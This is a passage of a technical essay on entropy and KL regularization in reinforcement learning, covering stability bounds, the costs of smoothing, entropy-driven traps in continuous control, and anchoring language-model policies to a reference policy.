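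Zhang and colleagues' own theorem uses a different condition and reaches the weaker conclusion that the weights converge, in expectation, to a region around the fixed point. The condition allows the policy's Lipschitz constant to be any size if the rewards are small enough to compensate, and it doesn't depend on the permitted range of the estimates. The requirement for small rewards limits this generality. A softmax policy depends only on Q/τ, so dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by ten. They also acknowledge that the region can be large and that the theorem doesn't cover how well the resulting policy performs.

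They then tested a softmax agent on Gordon's two roads, with a constant step size of 0.01 and, again, 10% random choices. At a temperature of 0.01, the estimates chattered. When they kept that temperature and divided the rewards by ten, the chattering disappeared. When they multiplied the rewards by four, the estimates chattered but didn't diverge. Each result comes from a single run, because averaging several runs can cancel out their peaks and valleys.

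The softmax agent has one fixed point in this task. Neither road's first step has a reward of its own, so both estimates end up equal to w. The agent then chooses at random, and w settles at −1.5. Near this point, a difference d between the two estimates changes the probability of the worse road by about 0.9d/(4τ). At τ = 0.01 that is 22.5d, so a difference of only 0.01 changes the probability by more than 20 percentage points, and w starts to move as well. The average update still shrinks d at any temperature, so the chattering seems to come from the randomness of individual updates, which continues to affect the estimates because the step size is constant.

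If that is right, shrinking the step size should stop the chattering. Guin and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, reran the example at τ = 0.01 with decreasing steps, and the chattering eventually disappeared. Zhang and colleagues had written, following Gordon, that decreasing steps would only slow it down. Both findings may be correct, since Gordon's agent was nearly greedy, and a policy that jumps at d = 0 reacts to noise of any size. Guin and Bhatnagar averaged their plots over five runs, which could hide some chattering, but based on the calculation above, I would also expect it to disappear.

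They also tested an actor-critic method, which stores the policy separately from the values and changes it more slowly, and saw no chattering. For SARSA, they note the same trade-off as Zhang and colleagues, that the policy exploits the value estimates poorly at a high temperature and chatters at a low one. Nobody has yet proved that a particular schedule for lowering the temperature works.

### Policy churn has a different cause

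Schaul and colleagues argue that the rapid changes, or churn, they measured in Atari agents resemble the oscillations above but have a different cause. Those oscillations occur because the agent can't represent the values of all its states at once. The Atari networks should be large enough to do so, and larger networks churned more. The researchers also broke the feedback loop by fixing the policy that generated the data in one test, and in another by also training the network on observed returns instead of its own estimates. Churn continued at a similar level in both tests, so noisy updates to the network are the most likely cause.

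The fixed-point theorems therefore don't explain churn or guarantee that smoothing will eliminate it. The bound for a single decision is more relevant, because it limits how much a Boltzmann policy can change when a noisy update shifts the values slightly. Schaul and colleagues expected stochastic policies to churn less for this reason, although one preliminary experiment suggested high churn in some actor-critic agents.

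Churn can also be useful. In many games, agents that took no deliberately random actions still learned well, apparently because their greedy policy changed often enough to make them try many different actions. Removing both the random actions and the churn often made performance collapse. But agents kept most of the benefit when they chose actions using a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates, so exploration needs far less churn than these agents produce.

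### The loss from a value error becomes quadratic

Smoothing also changes how much a value error costs. For a single decision, let π be the Boltzmann policy for the true values and π̂ the one for the estimates. The regularized objective J equals a constant minus τ times the divergence from π, so the loss from using the wrong values is

J(π) − J(π̂) = τ · KL(π̂‖π)

Write f(a) for the error Q̂(a) − Q(a), and m for the average of f under π̂. Since π̂ is proportional to π · exp(f/τ), the divergence works out as

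KL(π̂‖π) = log E[ exp( (m − f(a))/τ ) ]

where the average is over actions drawn from π̂. The quantity in the exponent has an average of zero and a range of at most 2ε/τ. Hoeffding's lemma limits the logarithm for any such quantity to one eighth of the squared range, which gives the bound of ε²/(2τ²) already used for trajectories. Multiplying by τ gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2τ)

A greedy choice can lose up to 2ε in reward, while a regularized policy loses at most ε²/(2τ) of its regularized objective. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore reduces the greedy bound by a factor of ten and the regularized bound by a factor of a hundred. The regularized bound is smaller whenever ε is below 4τ. In the example of the safe and unsafe actions, with τ = 0.1, the greedy agent loses 0.01 in reward and the smoothed agent loses 0.0005 of its regularized objective.

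Over many steps, the loss is τ times the discounted sum of the divergences along the agent's path. It is therefore at most ε²/(2τ(1−γ)), where ε is now the error in the soft Q-values. The corresponding bound for a greedy policy is 2ε/(1−γ).

### What the regularized objective hides

The greedy bound measures lost reward relative to the best possible policy, while the quadratic bound measures loss in the regularized objective relative to a policy that already gives up reward to stay random. In the example, the smoothed agent with wrong values earns 0.99475 on average, which is 0.00525 below the best possible reward. This shortfall is about ten times the agent's loss of 0.0005 in the regularized objective, but only about half the greedy agent's loss of reward.

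Small departures from the optimal regularized policy reduce the regularized objective only quadratically, because the objective is flat at its maximum. Expected reward alone is not maximized at that policy, so it can fall faster. Suppose the true gap between two actions' values is 0.1 and errors of 0.01 in each value reduce the estimated gap to 0.08, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The probability of choosing the better action falls from 73% to 69%, and expected reward falls by about 0.0041. The regularized objective falls by only about 0.0004, because the policy moves closer to uniform and its penalty shrinks. A greedy agent would lose no reward, since the errors are too small to change the ranking.

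At very high temperatures, an agent can score well without learning anything. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the same use of Hoeffding's lemma shows that the reference policy is within 1/(8τ) of the regularized optimum, or 0.0125 at τ = 10. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves the equivalent for sequential tasks, with a bound that also grows as the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

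### Learning from data, with and without an adequate model

The quadratic bound matters most when an agent can reduce its errors by collecting data. Value errors typically shrink as 1/√N with N samples, so a loss proportional to ε² shrinks as 1/N. Liu studies an agent that can sample the result of any action in any state, N times each. Writing h for the effective horizon, the worst-case regularized loss is, up to constants and logarithms, the smaller of

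√(h³/N) and h³/(τN)

The slower rate applies while the value errors are larger than the temperature, and the faster rate applies once they are smaller. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better over most of the relevant range. In simulations with h = 40, the loss followed the slower rate until N reached about h³/τ² and the faster rate after that.

The advantage disappears if the designer wants the ordinary, unregularized optimum. The temperature then has to be low enough that regularization barely reduces the return, which puts the agent back in the slower regime.

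More data also can't remove every error, because a neural network or linear model may be unable to represent the true values. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the model can represent them.

Under that assumption, the *Logarithmic Regret* analysis finds that the agent's regret, its total shortfall in the regularized objective over T rounds, grows only logarithmically with T. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. For single decisions, its regret bound adds a term proportional to Tζ²/τ, where ζ is the largest error, over all states and actions, of the best model available to the agent. The agent can therefore keep losing up to about ζ²/τ per round, which has the same form as ε²/(2τ). For episodes with several steps, the added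 term also grows as the cube of the episode's length.

This guarantee is better than a loss proportional to ζ only if the model's error, ζ, is small relative to the temperature, τ. With ζ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, ζ²/τ is 1, which is the whole range of rewards in a single decision, so the bound guarantees nothing. The algorithm also needs ζ as an input, although Hong and colleagues describe a way to search over candidate values. A single badly misjudged action anywhere makes ζ large, and Hong and colleagues warn that KL regularization can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare.

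### Averaging errors with a penalty toward the previous policy

So far the reference policy has stayed fixed. Some algorithms instead penalize departures from the agent's previous policy, so the reference changes after every iteration. Many small steps can still add up to a large change in behaviour, but each new policy depends on earlier value estimates as well as the latest one. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues analysed this effect of KL regularization in *Leverage the Average* (2020).

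The mechanism is easiest to see in a single state. If Q₀, Q₁ and so on are the successive estimates, each new policy is proportional to the previous one times exp(Q/τ). Starting from a uniform policy and multiplying k of these updates together gives

π_k(a) ∝ exp( (Q₀(a) + Q₁(a) + … + Q_{k−1}(a)) / τ )

This is a Boltzmann policy for the average of the k estimates, with a temperature of τ/k. Independent errors partly cancel in the average. Suppose one action is better by 0.01, and each estimate of that difference has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A greedy agent that uses only the latest estimate chooses the worse action about 46% of the time, however long it trains. After 400 iterations, the error in the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the worse action has the higher average only about 2% of the time.

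The falling temperature hurts stability. The error in the average shrinks as 1/√k, but the temperature shrinks as 1/k, so the error grows relative to the temperature. The agent becomes nearly greedy, and two training runs with different noise can still end with opposite choices if the actions are close enough in value.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight λ prevents this. The new policy is then proportional to the previous one raised to the power τ/(τ+λ), times exp(Q/(τ+λ)), so the influence of old estimates fades. In the long run, the agent follows a Boltzmann policy over a weighted average of the estimates that favours recent ones. The policy's temperature is fixed at λ, which sets how smooth it is, and the ratio τ/λ sets how far back the average extends. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent errors by about 77%.

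The penalty also limits the size of each update. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Matsubara, 2020) uses a bound on the KL divergence between consecutive policies that Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya proved in 2019. One part of the bound grows with the rewards and the other with the value error, and a larger combined weight on the two regularizers reduces both. The paper builds on this bound to guarantee that no update makes the policy worse, but for simplicity it sets the value error to zero.

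The effect of averaging is harder to analyze in a sequential task than in a single state, because each estimate evaluates a different policy and errors can carry over between iterations. Averaging also reduces only errors that vary. If a reward model overrates an action by 0.05 every time, the average overrates it by 0.05 too. When the only regularizer is a KL penalty toward the previous policy, the agent's preference for that action keeps growing with each update.

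## The case against smoothing: lost performance and probability left on bad actions

Smoothing lowers reward even when an agent's value estimates are exactly right, because the agent keeps taking actions that it correctly rates as worse. The loss can grow with the number of actions and the length of the task. A Boltzmann policy also gives every bad action some probability unless its reference policy gives that action none, so over many steps the agent may take an action it can't recover from.

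### The most that smoothing can cost

Let π* be a policy that maximizes the ordinary return, and let π_τ maximize the regularized objective. Write R(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward, and K(π) for the discounted sum of its KL divergences from the reference policy along its own path. The regularized objective is R(π) − τK(π). Since π_τ maximizes it and K is never negative,

R(π*) − τK(π*) ≤ R(π_τ) − τK(π_τ) ≤ R(π_τ)

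so the loss R(π*) − R(π_τ) is at most τK(π*). This short proof appears in Müller and Cayci (2024), *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*.

If π* always takes a single best action a*, its divergence from the reference in any state is log(1/π_ref(a*)). The discount factors add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives

loss with a KL penalty ≤ τ · log(1/π_ref(a*)) / (1−γ)

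loss with an entropy bonus ≤ τ · log|A| / (1−γ)

Here π_ref(a*) is the lowest probability that the reference policy assigns to the best action in any state. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) states the same bound for regularizers in general, with a constant in place of the logarithm.

With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100. With ten actions, an entropy bonus can reduce the return by up to 23. A KL penalty can reduce it by only about 1 if the reference policy takes the best action 90% of the time in every state, but by up to 69 if the reference takes it 0.1% of the time. If the reference never takes it, the bound on the loss is infinite.

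These bounds are somewhat pessimistic. For a single decision with ten actions, an entropy bonus can lower performance by at most 1.10τ, about half the bound of 2.30τ. The loss reaches this maximum when the best action leads nine tied actions by about 2.1τ. It is lower for smaller leads because each mistake does less harm, and for larger leads because mistakes are rarer. With 150,000 actions, roughly the vocabulary size of a large language model, the maximum loss is 8.7τ and the bound is 11.9τ.

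For any particular task, the loss also shrinks much faster than the bound once the temperature is low enough. With two actions and a gap of 1, a softmax policy at τ = 0.1 loses about 0.00005, while the bound is 0.07. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss in sequential tasks falls roughly as exp(−g/τ), where g is the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action in any state, and they prove a lower bound with the same exponent. A designer who knows that every gap is large can therefore smooth a little while losing almost no performance, but a greedy policy is also stable in such a task. In a task with many near-ties, g may be so small that the fast rate never matters.

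### Stability and performance trade off against each other

Raising the temperature tightens the bound on policy change from a reward error e, which is e/(2τ(1−γ)), and loosens the bound on lost return. When we multiply the two bounds for an entropy bonus, τ cancels:

[ e / (2τ(1−γ)) ] · [ τ · log|A| / (1−γ) ] = e · log|A| / (2(1−γ)²)

The temperature can only trade one guarantee against the other. For γ = 0.99, ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward error of 0.001, the product is 11.5. The table uses the slightly sharper tanh form of the policy-change bound:

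| Temperature τ | Largest policy change (total variation) | Largest loss of return, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 100 (no guarantee) |
| 1 | 0.05 | 100 (no guarantee) |

No row has both a stable policy and a small loss. Guaranteeing a policy change of at most 0.05 and a loss of at most 5 would require a reward error of about 0.00002 or less.

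Both factors are worst-case bounds. Most tasks should fall well within them, but a contrived task can come within about a factor of two of both. In one such task, the agent first chooses among ten equally good roads, with rewards slightly too high on five and slightly too low on the other five. At every later step, one action is better than each of nine others by about 2.1τ. The reward errors shift the choice of road by nearly the maximum amount, and each later step loses about 1.1τ.

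Switching to another smoothing formula wouldn't remove the trade-off. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) considers every rule that turns a list of values into probabilities. If a rule's expected value is always within δ of the best value, its sensitivity in total variation must be at least proportional to log|A|/δ. The Boltzmann formula achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

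Smoothing might also lose more reward than it protects. A reward error of e changes any policy's return by at most e/(1−γ), so the policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most 2e/(1−γ) under the right one. In the example, that is 0.2 out of 100, far less than smoothing might lose at any temperature in the table.

Value errors from other sources can cause larger losses. By Singh and Yee's bound, a greedy agent can lose up to 2 when ε = 0.01. If a designer wants errors of this size to at most double any action's probability, the ratio bound requires exp(2ε/τ) ≤ 2, so τ has to be at least 2.9ε, or 0.029. At that temperature, an agent smoothing over ten actions can lose up to 6.6 even without value errors. The main reasons to smooth therefore have to be predictable behaviour or benefits during learning.

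### Bad actions keep some probability

The ratio bound limits how much value errors can raise the probability of a catastrophic action, so it keeps that probability low only if it was already low without the errors. Suppose a state has one good action and 1,000 bad ones, each worse by g, and the reference policy is uniform. The odds of taking a bad action are 1,000 · exp(−g/τ). Getting them down to one in a million requires exp(g/τ) to be a billion, so g has to be about 21τ. If value errors of up to ε must not more than double any probability, τ has to be at least 2.9ε, and g therefore has to be at least about 60ε.

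A greedy policy needs a gap of only 2ε to avoid every bad action. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the same threshold to identify the states where errors can change an agent's greedy action. With ε = 0.01, the greedy policy is safe at any gap above 0.02, while the smoothed one needs a gap of 0.6. At a gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.029, each of the 1,000 bad actions is 32 times less likely than the good one, but the smoothed policy still takes one of them 97% of the time.

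Some smooth rules can give bad actions zero probability. Epasto and colleagues construct one that never picks an action whose value is more than δ below the best. With two actions, the better one's probability rises linearly from one half at a tie to 1 when its lead reaches δ. Replacing ordinary entropy with a variant called Tsallis entropy can also give bad actions zero probability. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) notes that this change also replaces log|A| in the loss bound with (|A|−1)/(2|A|), which is always below one half.

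But these rules cannot satisfy the ratio bound, which limits the factor by which an action's probability can grow when the values change. If an action has zero probability under one set of values and positive probability under another, no finite factor bounds the increase. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule can both satisfy such a bound and completely exclude actions whose values are more than δ below the best.

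The problem is worse for language models because they have so many actions. *TRE* (2026) contrasts the roughly 10 actions in an Atari game with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose the best action's value exceeds every other action's by exactly 10τ. A softmax policy would choose it 99.96% of the time with ten actions, but only 13% of the time with 150,000. Small error probabilities also compound over long outputs. A model that picks a valid token 99% of the time gets through 32 tokens without an error in 72% of attempts, and through 512 tokens in 0.6%. In *TRE*'s experiments, an entropy weight of 0.0001 gave significant gains at a horizon of 32 steps but no longer helped at 512.

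*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found this flattening in trained models. Before reinforcement learning, a few meaningful tokens held nearly all the probability. The bonus pushed the model to spread that probability over the rest of the vocabulary, because that was the easiest way to increase entropy. The paper proposes encouraging exploration only among the most probable tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) similarly suggests computing entropy only over the tokens the current model ranks highest. In a toy problem, this helped even when few actions were optimal and ordinary entropy didn't help.

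A KL penalty toward a pretrained model avoids much of this problem, because a token that the reference almost never produces stays rare without a large value gap. The 21τ figure applies to a uniform reference. If the reference policy gives the 1,000 bad actions a total probability of one in a million, and their values are lower than those of the other actions, the regularized policy will take them even less often.

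### Small gaps make mistakes likely but cheap

Greedy policies are unstable in states where the action gap is small, but a wrong choice there loses little reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes this argument, adding that where the gap is large, a wrong choice is less likely but loses more. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), noise does real damage only when it is about as large as the gap and neither is small.

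A greedy agent's average loss therefore depends on how common small gaps are. Suppose it makes separate decisions between two actions, with the gaps in value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Errors of up to ε = 0.01 can make it choose the wrong action only where the gap is below 0.02, which is 2% of decisions, and each mistake loses no more than the gap. The average loss is at most 2ε², or 0.0002. A softmax agent with τ = 0.1 and no errors loses about 0.008 per decision, roughly forty times as much.

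The greedy agent uses no regularization, yet its loss of actual reward here is quadratic in ε. With continuous actions, a greedy agent can get a quadratic bound in every state. Suppose the value falls by at least g·d² at a distance d from the best action, and the estimation error changes by at most Λ per unit of distance. Then an agent that chooses an action at distance d loses at least g·d² and at most Λ·d, so d is at most Λ/g and the loss is at most Λ²/g. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a general version of this result.

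The argument is weaker in long tasks. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* points out that errors can spread between states, so a clearly inferior action may look best if it leads to states whose estimated values are much too high. The argument also counts only reward, so it doesn't apply if one of two nearly tied actions causes damage that the reward omits.

### Mixing good and bad actions, or risking all of one

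When the gap is below 2ε, the greedy policy may take the wrong action every time. A smoothed policy takes it some of the time whether the estimates are right or wrong. In the example of the safe and unsafe actions, with τ = 0.1, the smoothed policy takes the unsafe action with probability 47.5% when the values are correct and 52.5% when they are wrong. Xu warns that, for the same reason, a smoothed language model may produce subtly flawed or fabricated content if the reward model scores that content almost as highly as a correct answer.

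Defenders of smoothing can reply that it avoids an all-or-nothing failure. Suppose an agent faces this choice in 100 states, and one flaw in the reward model shifts the values by 0.01 in the same direction in all of them. If the flaw favours the unsafe action, a greedy agent takes the unsafe action in all 100 states, while the smoothed agent takes it in about 52.

This protection is worth almost nothing if the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either action, because the greedy agent then also takes the unsafe action in about half the states. Its value also depends on the type of harm. When harms add up and a very large total is especially bad, taking the unsafe action in about half the states is better than gambling between none and all of them. But if a single unsafe action is irreversible, a smoothed agent with correct values has only a 0.16% chance of getting through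 ten such choices safely. A greedy agent with correct values always gets through, and one with the same error in all ten choices, equally likely to favour either action, gets through half the time.

### How an entropy bonus can favour the wrong path

In a single decision with a uniform reference, smoothing always gives the better of two actions the higher probability. Over several steps, this order can reverse, because soft Q-values also include the entropy the agent expects to collect later.

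Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, illustrate this with a two-step task where each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, actions within 0.1 of zero earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose an action near zero.

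With an entropy bonus, γ = 0.99 and τ = 1, the soft Q-values of the first choice are

good state: 0.99 · log( 0.2·e¹ + 1.8·e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.603

bad state: 0.99 · log( 2·e⁻¹ ) = −0.304

With the entropy bonus included, the bad state has the higher value at a temperature of 1. It earns 2 less in reward, but the agent can spread its probability over an interval ten times as wide, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, in entropy. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the good state would have the higher value.

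The exact Boltzmann policy goes to the bad state only 57% of the time. Zhang, Chang and Gao also ran soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns with an entropy bonus, and it went to the bad state in almost every attempt. Their version of SAC draws actions from a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't easily divide its probability between the two halves, so a modest preference for the bad state became a nearly complete one. PPO without an entropy bonus learned the correct policy.

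They then show how to build such traps into any task with continuous actions, using a construction called entropic bifurcation. The designer chooses a state and inserts a new intermediate state before each of its possible successors. In the intermediate state, one interval of actions leads to the original successor and another leads to a dead end. The designer can give the intermediate state any soft value by adjusting the widths of the intervals and the reward at the dead end. These soft values determine the regularized policy in the chosen state, so the designer can produce any policy there. The designer can also keep the ordinary optimal policy unchanged by adjusting the reward for continuing. If the designer repeats this in every state, the regularized optimum can be as bad as the worst policy in the original task.

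The theorem proves that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the temperature is fixed before the task is chosen, so a designer facing one of these tasks could still lower the temperature. The failure is consistent with the loss bounds above, which permit a large loss when the optimal policy has to be precise. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy has infinite KL divergence from a uniform reference.

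### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang, Chang and Gao tested whether this happens in realistic control problems, using five random seeds for each algorithm. The tasks were steering a fast-moving vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot. SAC performed worse than PPO in all three. In a simpler version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, SAC learned well.

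SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone can't show that entropy was responsible. The researchers therefore trained a second network on SAC's own data to estimate ordinary Q-values, which leave out future entropy. In one critical state, the vehicle was about to leave the path. The soft Q-values were highest for an action that took it further away. The ordinary Q-values were highest in a small region containing the right correction, which PPO had also learned, so SAC's data did contain the information it needed.

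They also built a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that switches to the ordinary Q-values wherever the two sets of values disagree strongly. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations, with higher scores being better. Hopper is a standard test in which a one-legged robot hops forward:

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
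| SAC, automatic τ | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the vehicle is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between runs, but the quadrotor result is clearer. Automatically adjusting a single temperature for all states helped on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor, which suggests that the right amount of smoothing differs between states. The researchers don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because the two sets of values are hard to compare reliably when actions have many dimensions. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) also argues that mixing entropy into value estimates biases them, and proposes learning reward and entropy separately.

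Entropy helped in the three other tasks that Zhang, Chang and Gao tried. SAC beat PPO on Hopper, on swinging up and balancing a two-part arm, and on getting around a wall to reach a goal. In the wall task, PPO settled in front of the wall because moving straight toward the goal earned an immediate reward. SAC's entropy bonus distorted the values here too, but the distortion made SAC try wider movements, and it found the way around.

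Entropy can also make a policy less sensitive to noise in the agent's observations. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained ten PPO agents at each of five entropy settings to control chaotic systems, and found that agents trained with entropy regularization were more robust to noise added to their observations. This benefit is different from stability under value errors, but it may matter more for an agent with noisy sensors.

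### Lowering the temperature to zero

Since smoothing helps exploration but reduces reward, one compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) proves that the value estimates then converge to the ordinary optimal values if the agent can compute each update exactly. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to the temperature if the temperature falls more slowly than γᴺ, where N is the number of updates, and convergence is as fast as without regularization if it falls faster. The theorem doesn't show which schedule suits a particular task.

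In a single decision with a uniform reference, the policy approaches an even split among the best actions as the temperature τ approaches zero, but in a sequence of decisions it may not. Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally good. After A, the agent has two equally good choices, and after B only one of its two choices is good. At a low temperature, the penalty is about τ log 2 after B and zero after A, so the soft Q-values of A and B differ by about γτ log 2. The policy depends on this difference divided by τ, so it favours A by odds of about 2^γ, or roughly 2 to 1 when γ = 0.99, however low the temperature gets.

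With finitely many states and actions, the policy does converge. Müller and Cayci identify the limit as the optimal policy with the smallest total divergence from the reference along its own path. Jhaveri and colleagues get a different limit with temperature decoupling, which computes values at one temperature, σ, and acts at a higher one, τ. In the example, the difference between A and B becomes γσ log 2 and the odds become 2^(γσ/τ). With σ = τ², the odds are 1.07 at τ = 0.1 and approach 1 as τ falls.

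Jhaveri and colleagues tested this decoupling in a task with three states. As the temperature fell, the learned policy in the first state concentrated on one of two equally good actions without the decoupling, but approached an even split with it. They acknowledge that their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't establish how low the temperatures must be for a given accuracy.

Decoupling controls only the value error that regularization adds. Errors from limited data or a faulty reward model don't shrink when σ is reduced, so the ratio of value error to acting temperature, ε/τ, still grows as τ falls.

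A designer could instead lower only σ and keep τ high enough for stability. In Zhang, Chang and Gao's two-step task, values computed at a very low σ are close to the ordinary ones, so future entropy no longer makes the bad state attractive. An agent acting at τ = 1 would then choose the good state 88% of the time instead of 43%, and its average final reward would rise from −0.15 to 0.76. The policy-change bound would still hold at τ = 1, because lowering σ does not increase the value error caused by a given reward error. However, these values are computed as if the agent will act almost perfectly later on, but it will keep acting randomly. It may therefore choose a path that is best if followed precisely but dangerous if it sometimes takes a wrong action.

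## The case for anchoring to a trusted reference policy

The stability bounds for Boltzmann policies hold for any fixed reference, including a uniform one that gives each harmful action the same probability as each good one. A better reference can also protect against harmful actions. Suppose a designer has a safe reference policy, meaning one that never takes some harmful actions and very rarely takes the others. Most real references are learned approximations whose flaws can undo this protection, but the argument for anchoring is clearest if we set that problem aside.

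### Harmful actions start from a low base

The Boltzmann formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q/τ)/Z. An action the reference never takes therefore keeps a probability of zero, no matter how much the agent overestimates its value. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that every policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference also gives such actions zero probability.

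A limit on total variation distance doesn't have this property. Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward. If those are the actions the designers fear, the agent makes them as likely as the limit allows. A limit of 0.05 permits a 5% chance of an action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

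Exact zeros are uncommon in language models, which give nearly every token some probability, so the low starting point of rare actions usually matters more. Z is the reference's average of exp(Q/τ), so it is at least as large as the smallest of those terms. If the estimated Q-values in a state span a range B, then

π(a) / π_ref(a) ≤ exp(B/τ)

This bound depends only on the range of the value estimates, not their accuracy, and a designer can enforce that range by clipping them. With values between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, no probability can grow by a factor of more than 22,026, so an action with a reference probability of one in a billion stays below about 2.2 in 100,000. At τ = 1 it stays below 2.8 in a billion, but at τ = 0.05 it could reach about one third.

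For long tasks the bound can be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, soft Q-values can span a range of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and the factor at τ = 0.1 becomes exp(1000). The bound is much tighter for a language model that gets one reward for its complete output. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the stability bound, so the probability of any complete output grows by at most a factor of exp(B/τ), where B is now the range of the reward.

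### The regularized optimum as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the Boltzmann formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/τ) is the evidence from the reward r, and the regularized optimum is the posterior. For any two actions, training adds their reward difference, divided by τ, to their log-odds under the reference.

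Suppose the reference takes an unsafe action 1% of the time, and a flawed reward function gives that action 0.1 more reward than the safe one. With a KL coefficient of τ = 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of the unsafe action by about 2.7, raising its probability to 2.7%. At τ = 0.01, it multiplies the odds by 22,026, raising the probability to 99.6%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same general point that a strong penalty produces only a modest update.

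Dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect as counting the evidence ten times. That would be reasonable if the designer had ten independent reward models that agreed. With a single reward model, the agent becomes more confident in whatever errors that model has.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why fine-tuning needs the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy for a language model produces only the highest-scoring outputs, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The penalty keeps the relative probabilities of equally scored outputs the same as in the reference model, which preserves its variety and fluency.

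The reading also covers absolute rules. To stop a model from cursing, a designer can define the target as the reference with all outputs that contain curses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to 1. If 1% of the reference's outputs contain curses, this target is 0.01 nats from the reference. The designer can sample from it without any training by drawing outputs from the reference until one contains no curses. Korbak and colleagues argue that keeping the target separate from the method of reaching it helps to distinguish choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly.

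*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole trajectory. The equivalence is exact if the agent can produce any distribution over trajectories. In a random environment it can't, because the Bayesian posterior would make both good actions and lucky environment responses more likely, but the agent controls only its actions.

The Bayesian reading doesn't determine what temperature to use. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the reading doesn't yet explain why reward is observed to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. A partial explanation is that if rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the Bayesian update at temperature τ raises the average reward by σ²/τ at a KL divergence of σ²/(2τ²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). But this relation holds for the optimal policies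 at different temperatures, and a policy partway through training needn't be one of them.

### What a KL budget allows

A designer may prefer to limit the divergence directly. Let E be any event, such as a catastrophe, with probability p under the agent's policy and p₀ under the reference. Grouping all outcomes into "E" and "not E" can't increase the KL divergence, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀))

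The terms p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p) are the negative of an entropy over two outcomes, so they add up to at least −ln 2. The term −(1−p) ln(1−p₀) is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

π(E) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/π_ref(E))

For a one-in-a-billion event, the denominator is about 20.7. A budget of 10 nats therefore limits the event's probability only to 10.69/20.72, or about 0.52. The bound isn't loose here, as the exact solutions of the first inequality show:

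| KL budget (nats) | Simple bound | Largest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97.1% |

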